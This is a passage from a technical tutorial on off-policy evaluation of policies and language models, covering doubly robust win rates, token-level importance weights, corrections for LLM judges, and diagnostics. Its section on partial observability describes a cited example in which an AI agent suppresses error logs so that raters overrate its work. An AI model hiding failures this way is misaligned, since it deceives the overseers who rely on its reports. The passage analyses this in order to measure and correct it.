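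A low r² is a reason to look for a missing variable, but it does not identify the variable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying hidden types of raters requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise comparisons. Recording relevant facts about the raters is usually simpler.

### A doubly robust win rate

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts the doubly robust estimator to comparisons. Each record contains a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂ from the old model, and a choice Z, which is 1 if the rater preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise. A preference model ĝ(x,y,y') predicts the probability that a rater prefers y to y'. It can be a Bradley–Terry model or a more flexible model.

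The estimated win rate over the old model is the average over records of

½ E_(y~π_e) [ ĝ(x,y,y₁) + ĝ(x,y,y₂) ] + ½ ( w₁ − w₂ ) ( Z − ĝ(x,y₁,y₂) ),

where w₁ and w₂ are the importance weights of the two logged responses. The first part is the direct method, which compares new responses with the logged ones, and the second is the usual weighted correction. The weights have opposite signs because underestimating y₁ in a comparison means overestimating y₂.

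Suppose the weights are 3 and 0.5 and the model predicts a 60% chance that the rater chooses y₁. The correction is ½ × 2.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 if the rater chooses y₁ and ½ × 2.5 × (−0.6) = −0.75 otherwise. If the two weights are equal, the correction is zero, however wrong the prediction was.

If overlap holds, the estimate converges to the true win rate when either the preference model or the old model's response probabilities are correct. If both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, as before. This true win rate is measured among the people who supplied the ratings, so the estimator would still give the programming company 42%.

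Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on movie reviews that language models completed from their first five words. A sentiment classifier acted as the rater, and its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For the wrong preference model, they used random numbers between 0 and 1. For the wrong response probabilities, they used the old model as it was before fine-tuning on reviews. With a 125-million-parameter model, the true win rate was 0.681. When both components were wrong, the error was much larger than when either was right, and it barely fell beyond 800 records.

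They also reported mean squared errors for a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows their square roots:

| What was wrong | 500 records | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Response probabilities | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

In theory, the errors in the second and third rows should both shrink to zero, but with a wrong preference model the error stops falling at about 0.13. This is probably because Xu and colleagues capped the importance weights (at 100 when the response probabilities were correct), and a cap leaves part of the preference model's error uncorrected. The test is also limited because random numbers are an extreme kind of misspecification and the simulated rater's preferences had no cycles or group differences.

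### Why long responses make the weights unreliable

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the response's importance weight is the product of one ratio per token, just as the weight for a series of treatment decisions is the product of one ratio per decision.

Suppose each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability and independently of the others. The average squared weight is then 1.01 raised to the number of tokens. For a 500-token response this is about 145, so 145 logged responses carry about as much information as one response from the new model. At 1,000 tokens, about 21,000 logged responses are needed.

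*VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, explains that adjusting the weight for response length reduces variance but adds bias. If every token's ratio is 1.02, the true weight is about 7 for a response of 100 tokens and 20,000 for one of 500 tokens. Averaging the ratios over tokens gives both responses a weight of 1.02.

Landesberg and Narayan show that access to token probabilities does not solve the problem. They collected responses to 4,961 prompts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and four other configurations, then fed the recorded responses back through the models to obtain token probabilities:

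| New configuration | Effective sample size, raw weights | After smoothing the weights | Old responses typical of the new configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and instructions, new random seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Same model, different instructions | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful responses | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

In the first row, the two policies are identical, so every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100%. The researchers suggest that differences in tokenization and inconsistent results from the model provider corrupted the probabilities.

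Smoothing produced high effective sample sizes, but importance sampling still ordered only 47% of configuration pairs correctly, about as good as guessing. The old model rarely wrote the kinds of responses that the new configurations typically produced, and smoothing cannot add information about those responses. A high effective sample size after smoothing is therefore not evidence of good overlap. The doubly robust estimator did no better than the direct method with a corrected judge, and both ordered about 94% of the pairs correctly.

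*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) replaces the probability ratios with weights based on meaning. It represents each prompt and response as an embedding, a list of numbers, and chooses weights that make the human-rated old responses resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It then corrects an automated judge's average rating for the new model by adding the weighted average difference between the human ratings and the judge's ratings (human minus judge) on the old responses.

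In a test on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, this method estimated GPT-4's win rate with an average error of 0.049. The doubly robust estimator, with weights from a classifier, had an error of 0.088. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 0.010 and 0.065. The method requires the judge's error to be similar for responses with similar embeddings. An embedding that places a correct proof next to one with a subtle mistake creates the same state-aliasing problem as a patient record that omits severity.

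The weights are much easier to find when the new policy is a simple modification of the old one. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N responses and a scoring function picks the highest-scoring one. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, calculate the weight from a response's rank. If ties have negligible probability and a share F of the model's responses score lower, the weight is

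w = N × F^(N−1).

For N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile has a weight of 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9, and one at the median has a weight of 0.5. The evaluator can estimate F by sampling more responses, without token probabilities. The resulting doubly robust estimator remains valid when the reward model is wrong. The weights never exceed N, but the effective sample size falls from 44% of the records at N = 4 to 3% at N = 64.

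Schweisthal and colleagues also show why the selection score is a poor estimate of value. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average score of the selected responses kept rising as N increased, but their accuracy could peak and then fall.

### Raters who see only part of the work

When context is hidden, the rater may know something the reward model does not. Raters also commonly lack information themselves, especially when a model uses software tools and they see only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives an early formal account of this second problem. It distinguishes a policy's true value from its apparent value, which is the value raters would expect from the part they can see. In one example, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages.

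Suppose a successful installation leaves the log empty and a failed one normally prints an error. An old agent and a new agent both succeed 60% of the time, but the new one suppresses the errors. Raters score a visible error as 0 and an empty log as 0.9, because they are not quite sure it means success. The old agent's apparent value is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, slightly below its true value of 0.60. The new agent's log is always empty, so its apparent value is 0.90.

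A perfect model of these ratings would predict 0.90 for the new agent, and a doubly robust correction based on the same ratings would have the same target. The problem is in the ratings, so a better reward model cannot fix it.

Knowing how raters interpret the log helps only in some cases. Lang and colleagues prove that the true value can remain undetermined even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the raters' beliefs. In their installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so we cannot infer from the ratings how much the rater would value each case separately.

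To correct the new agent's apparent value, the evaluator can give raters the complete record for a random sample of its work. If their scores average 0.30 lower with the complete record than with the log alone, the evaluator can subtract 0.30.

### Correcting an automated judge

Companies increasingly use language models as judges, and a similar correction works for them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) studies a method called prediction-powered inference, which adds the average difference between human and judge ratings on a small sample:

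V̂ = (judge's average on many responses) + (average of human rating − judge's rating on m responses).

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 5,000 responses from the new model. On another 200 responses chosen at random from the same model, the judge accepts 78% and people accept 70%. The judge's rate is 8 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. This is the doubly robust formula with all weights equal to 1, because people rated the new model's own responses.

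The judge helps more when it disagrees with people less often. The 200 human ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.032. If the judge and the people disagree on 10% of responses, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.022, which would take about twice as many human ratings to reach without the judge. If they disagree on 20%, the standard error is 0.032, so the judge doesn't make the estimate more precise.

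The correction can fail if the human ratings are for the old model's responses. Suppose the judge overrates long answers by 0.15 and is otherwise accurate. If 20% of the old model's answers and 80% of the new model's are long, the old ratings give a correction of −0.03, but the correct value for the new model is −0.12. The estimate is 0.09 too high. Xiang, Zhang and Cai prove that the bias equals this difference between the judge's average errors on the two models.

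*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead uses the judge's error rates to estimate the share of good responses. If the judge accepts 95% of good responses and 40% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 80% implies that (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 73% of responses are good. This works even if the new model produces a different share of good responses, as long as the error rates stay the same, which they might not in the example with long answers.

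Landesberg and Narayan fit a curve from the judge's score to a more trusted rating, with response length as an additional input. This reduced the root mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.026. Nominal 95% confidence intervals based on the raw judge scores never contained the true value, while intervals that accounted for the correction contained it about 95% of the time. Because the trusted ratings came from GPT-5, the experiment shows that a cheap judge can approximate an expensive one, but it doesn't show that either agrees with people.

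On three other policies, their method was more precise than the error-rate correction, with an error of 0.004 against 0.061. But when they changed the share of positive cases in the calibration data from about 50% to 30% or 70%, their method's bias reached about 0.14 in either direction, while the error-rate correction stayed nearly unbiased. An evaluator who cannot make the calibration sample resemble the new data may therefore prefer the error-rate correction.

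Their curve, fitted to the old model's responses, worked for three of the four new configurations but overrated the deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. They recommend collecting 50 to 200 trusted ratings for each new model and checking whether the average remaining error is zero. In a separate programming test, GPT-4o-mini's judgments of its own code also failed this check.

The correction can work in principle with only a few labels, but the estimate will be imprecise. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), tests on uncorrected judge scores produced false positives, while corrected tests kept the false positive rate near its intended level. The accompanying software requires at least 15 human labels. In the example with 10% disagreement, 15 labels would leave a standard error of about 0.08, which is too large to detect most differences between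 competing models.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge for many groups of responses at once, so that biases such as favoring long answers and favoring models from the judge's own family do not cancel each other out. In tests on pairwise preferences, this reduced errors for groups the researchers specified and for groups they did not. It should make a correction more likely to hold when the new model writes longer answers or belongs to a different family, but human ratings of a sample of the new model's own responses are still needed to check this. Those ratings must also be collected carefully, since raters who see only an agent's log would train the judge to treat an empty log as reliable.

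## Test the estimate and report what it can support

Researchers can test an estimate for a new model directly by having people rate the model's own responses. But a hospital usually has no outcomes under its new policy, so it has to look for signs of error in the old records.

### Checks on the existing records

The residuals are the differences r_i − r̂(s_i,a_i) between recorded and predicted rewards. The first test is to average them separately for each action and each value of a variable that the reward model leaves out. If the hospital had recorded severity, treated mild patients would have an average residual of 0.90 − 0.58 = 0.32, with a standard error of 0.03. Even without severity, the ambulance records would give reason to suspect the reward model, because the average residual is −0.04 for treated patients who came by ambulance and 0.16 for the other treated patients.

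This check finds recorded variables that predict reward, including partial substitutes for the missing one, but it cannot detect a missing variable that is unrelated to anything else in the records. A large residual can also be harmless. If treatment were assigned by coin flip, the residuals for mild and severe patients would cancel in the estimate for treating everyone.

The next check is to refit the models with more state variables, all recorded before the decision. For a series of decisions, these can include the time step, the previous action and earlier measurements. Adding the ambulance and the blood test to the hospital's models changes the estimate for treating everyone from 0.58 to about 0.62, and the estimate for treating no one from 0.68 to about 0.62. The apparent advantage of treating no one disappears, but the estimates are still far from the true values of 0.70 for treating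 everyone and 0.50 for treating no one. Adding variables can also move the estimate in the wrong direction, as adding the time step did in ModelFail. If the estimate doesn't change, the added variables may be unrelated to the missing one.

The next step is to compare the direct, importance-sampling and doubly robust estimates. The gap between the direct and doubly robust estimates is the average correction, so its standard error is calculated from the individual corrections, not by comparing the two estimates' confidence intervals. If software had stored the hospital's action probabilities, the gap for the policy of treating everyone would be 0.12 with a standard error of 0.025, far more than chance would explain.

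A large gap with a large standard error may come from poor overlap alone. Yang and colleagues simulated poor overlap with 10% of patients treated and found an RMSE of 2.31 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.51 for the direct method, even though both models were correct. Agreement is uninformative if both models omit the same variable, as in the hospital example.

A low effective sample size, (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², is a warning that a few records dominate the estimate. When the policy being evaluated is to treat everyone, the hospital's 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 320 with the correct probabilities and 500 with probabilities that omit severity. The faulty weights look better here, so a high effective sample size is not evidence that the weights are right.

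Over many decisions, a sample can make the product of importance weights look less variable than it is. In a simulation from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the exact variance of this product was 256 at 16 decisions, about 73,000 at 32 and 5.8 billion at 64. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated records was lower at 64 decisions than at 32, because records with enormous weights were too rare to appear. Self-normalizing the weights can make a value estimate from such a sample look reasonable. Thomas and Brunskill note that with a single record, their weighted doubly robust estimator is an unbiased estimate of the logging policy's value. It moves toward the target policy's value only as records accumulate.

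A final test is to repeat the evaluation on a quarter, half and all of the records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example with a single decision whose effect varies from case to case. A linear reward model that omitted this variation had a bias of −0.072 and an RMSE of 0.093 at 1,000 records, and its error leveled off as the data grew. The doubly robust estimator, which used the same model with exact action probabilities, had a bias of 0.002 and an RMSE of 0.076, and its error kept falling.

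The evaluator can't observe the error directly in real records, but can check whether the gap between the two estimates persists as its standard error shrinks. If both models were wrong in the same way, there would be no gap.

### Why matching the logging policy's value proves little

A popular check is to estimate the logging policy's own value with the reward model and compare it with the average recorded reward. In the hospital example, the blind model's estimate matches that average exactly, at 0.63, but the model still ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The check is useful only for catching coding mistakes or an incomplete fit.

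The same thing can happen with a series of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates a shop that sets a discount for each of 40 arriving customers. Frequent discounts lead later customers to expect them, which reduces demand at any price. The survey uses the direct method with fitted Q-evaluation to rank six policies from 500 logged sequences.

As a first check, the method had to estimate the logging policy's value with an average error of at most 0.05 over ten repetitions and every error below 0.20. The table shows the average results for two logs, one from choosing every discount at random and the other from seven past pricing policies. All the fixed rules included some random choices.

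| Policy | True value | Estimate from random discounts | Estimate from seven past policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 3.95 | 3.72 | 3.92 |
| 5% discount | 3.87 | 3.72 | 3.80 |
| 10% discount | 3.78 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Policy learned offline | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Random discounts | 3.61 | 3.62 | 3.58 |
| Highest immediate profit | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.66 |

With random discounts, the estimate for the logging policy was off by only 0.01, but the estimated ranking was essentially unrelated to the true one (average rank correlation of −0.04). The ranking error came from states missing from the log, not from a missing variable. Random discounts kept customers' expectations high, while the no-discount policy spent 75% of its time at expectation levels below almost all of those in the log. The doubly robust estimator could not correct this because the effective sample size for the no-discount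 policy was about 1.5. The log from seven past policies covered the missing states and raised the direct method's rank correlation to 0.70.

### Build a simulation with a known answer

No check on real records can rule out a shared blind spot, so it helps to simulate how much error one would cause. The evaluator defines a process with a complete state and about the same numbers of records and decisions, and about the same overlap, as the real data. The evaluator can then calculate the target policy's true value exactly or estimate it from a very large number of simulated runs.

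The next step is to generate hundreds of logs under the logging policy and hide one variable at a time, first from the reward model, then from the action-probability model, then from both. Bias and variance should be recorded separately for each case.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* has a good model for such a test, based on home visits to struggling families. A family's level of functioning ranges from 0 to 4 and changes by at most one per period. Without an extra visit, the level rises with probability 0.15 and falls with probability 0.30. With one, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15. The reward is 0.25 times the level, minus a burden of up to 0.5 for a visit. The logging policy visits with probability 0.6 at level 0, falling to 0.2 at level 4. The target policy visits with probability 0.9 at levels 0 and 1, and 0.1 otherwise.

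The table shows the errors over 500 simulated logs, each with 500 families and 16 periods. The value model, Q̂, estimates later rewards. The true value is about 5.6, and no policy can earn more than 16.

| Estimator | Value model | Action probabilities | Bias (standard error) | Standard deviation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | Right | | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Direct method | Wrong | | 0.38 (0.01) | 0.17 | 0.41 |
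| Doubly robust | Right | Right | −0.03 (0.03) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Right | −0.02 (0.03) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | Right | Wrong | 0.08 (0.29) | 6.42 | 6.42 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Wrong | 1.71 (0.34) | 7.67 | 7.86 |
| Importance sampling | | Right | −0.06 (0.05) | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Importance sampling | | Wrong | 79.12 (1.58) | 35.4 | 86.7 |

The direct method with a wrong model has a lower RMSE (0.41) than the doubly robust estimator with everything right (0.76), but most of the direct method's error is bias. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of families, the doubly robust estimator with the same wrong model would match the direct method's RMSE at about 2,000 families.

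When the action probabilities are wrong but the value model is right, the doubly robust estimates vary so much that 500 logs are too few to distinguish a bias of 0.5 from none. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take about 46,000 logs. Importance sampling with wrong probabilities is easier to judge, because its average estimate of about 85 is impossible.

It also helps to record how often the 95% confidence interval contains the true value. In a version with eight periods and 1,000 families, the intervals for importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator contained it 94% to 95% of the time. For the blind hospital model, the figure would be close to zero.

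### Choose an estimator

A simulation can also help choose an estimator, but the best one depends on the setting. Voloshin and colleagues counted how often each method's error came within 10% of the smallest. MAGIC combined with fitted Q-evaluation did so 30.0% of the time, fitted Q-evaluation alone 23.7%, and the recommended form of pure importance sampling only 4.7%. When they hid part of the state in a small test problem, methods that combined a model with importance weights did substantially better than direct methods.

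Voloshin and colleagues recommend MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation when misspecification is severe, but they admit that an evaluator often cannot tell how severe it is. The recommendation also depends on good action probabilities, since badly estimated ones made the combined methods worse than a simple direct method. In Enduro, a racing game with 1,000 steps per episode, no direct method convincingly beat the average reward in the logged data. The difference between the policies can matter more than the length of the episodes. Starting from an easy case, longer episodes made the error about 10 times larger, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made it about 100 times larger.

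Newer work tries to make the choice from held-out records without relying on squared one-step errors, which include noise. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, propose the LSTD-Tournament, which gives each candidate Q_i the score

max_j | average of Q_j(s,a) × ( Q_i(s,a) − r − γ Q_i(s',π_e) ) |

and selects the candidate with the lowest score. The true value function scores zero with unlimited data, because its one-step errors average to zero in every state.

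They tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using candidates from simulators with different gravity or noise. It was the most reliable method overall. But every method's error rose when they left out the true simulator and used candidates increasingly far from it.

The theory behind the tournament assumes that one candidate is right. If none is, the tournament can select the worse candidate, as the earlier two-state example shows. Suppose the candidates are the best linear fit, with a coefficient of 0.097, and the LSTD solution, with a coefficient of 7.5. Both are multiples of the same feature, and LSTD's errors average to zero when multiplied by that feature, so LSTD gets a perfect score. The tournament would select LSTD's estimate of 7.5 for a return of 1, although the other estimate, 0.097, is much closer.

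van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, multiply the one-step errors by Q_i − Q_j instead. If Q_j happens to be right, this difference is exactly the error of Q_i. Subtracting a penalty based on the squared difference allows for the case in which no candidate is right, and the paper proves guarantees relative to the best one available. The basic version needs a condition on how errors carry over from one step to the next. A second version avoids the condition but requires an estimate of the occupancy ratio. In the experiments, the basic version was often more accurate than the LSTD-Tournament on Hopper and about as accurate on a second benchmark.

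None of these methods can detect a variable missing from the records. The hospital example has only one decision, and the blind model's errors average to zero for both treated and untreated patients, so the model would get a perfect score.

### The policy with the highest estimate

Evaluators usually compare several policies and pick the one with the highest estimate, which favors policies whose estimates are too high. Suppose ten policies all have a true value of 0.60, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 0.68. With 100 policies, it averages about 0.73.

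*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recommends evaluating the chosen policy on data not used to choose it. This removes inflation due to chance, but not inflation due to misspecification. Of the four hospital policies considered earlier (treating everyone, no one, only severe cases or only mild cases), the blind model gives the highest estimate, 0.68, to treating no one, even though that policy has the lowest true value and its estimate has the largest positive error. New records from the same clinicians would give 0.68 again.

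The pricing simulation shows the same effect. With data logged under random discounts, the policy learned offline had the highest average estimate, although three of the other five policies were better. Learned policies are especially likely to be overestimated if they were trained using a model with the same faults as the evaluator's, because training then favors actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

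A report should also include a separate confidence interval for the difference between two policies. Researchers used data from 37 adults in the HeartSteps trial to evaluate rules for sending activity suggestions. Sending suggestions only when people were at home or work appeared to add about 55 steps (22%) in the half hour after each decision, compared with sending none. But the interval for the difference ran from −0.016 to 0.402 on the log scale used in the analysis, so the data are consistent with no effect.

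### A sample report

If clinicians chose the treatments and nobody recorded severity, the hospital could report its evaluation as follows. Where an entry gives two figures, the first is for treating everyone and the second for treating no one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Recovery rate if the hospital treated everyone or no one, from the records of 1,000 patients |
| Variables omitted | Severity, which clinicians saw and which probably affects recovery. Ambulance arrival and a blood test are partial substitutes |
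| Source of action probabilities | Estimated from the same columns as the reward model, so they share its blind spot |
| Overlap | 500 treated and 500 untreated patients, effective sample size 500 for each policy. Overlap among severe cases is unknown |
| Direct, importance-sampling and doubly robust estimates | 0.58 and 0.68 by all three methods (standard errors 0.022 and 0.021) |
| Difference | −0.10, with a 95% interval of −0.16 to −0.04 that covers chance variation only |
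| Estimates with the ambulance and blood test added | 0.62 and 0.62 |
| Estimates using them as proxies for severity | 0.70 and 0.50 (standard errors about 0.04 and 0.06), if the proxy assumptions hold |
| Sensitivity range | 0.36 to 0.74 and 0.43 to 0.80, for Γ = 4. The ranking could reverse from a Γ of about 1.3 |
| Reason for the choice of Γ | Ambulance arrival alone changes the odds of treatment by a factor of up to 2.5, and severity could matter more |
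| Decision supported | Neither policy. Keep the current practice and run a small randomized trial |

If the report gave only the three standard estimates and their difference, a reader would conclude that the treatment harms patients. The estimates change a lot when the analysts account for how ill patients were, which is a good reason not to withdraw the treatment. The proxy estimates favor treating everyone, but they rest on assumptions that the hospital cannot test.

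A small live trial is needed when a plausible hidden influence could reverse the decision, or when the new policy would often use actions or reach states that are rare in the records. It may be unnecessary if even the low end of a realistic sensitivity range is better than current practice. Here the low end for treating everyone is 0.36, well below the current recovery rate of 0.63.

The trial can be fairly small if the effect is large. If 70% of treated and 50% of untreated patients recover, about 90 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points with the same probability would take about 370 per group. The hospital should set rules in advance for stopping early. It should include only patients for whom clinicians are unsure about treatment, so the result would apply directly only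 to similar patients.

For a series of decisions, the trial should assign each patient to a whole policy instead of randomizing each decision separately. In the pricing simulation, randomizing each discount separately tried every action but rarely reached the states that the best policy would have produced.
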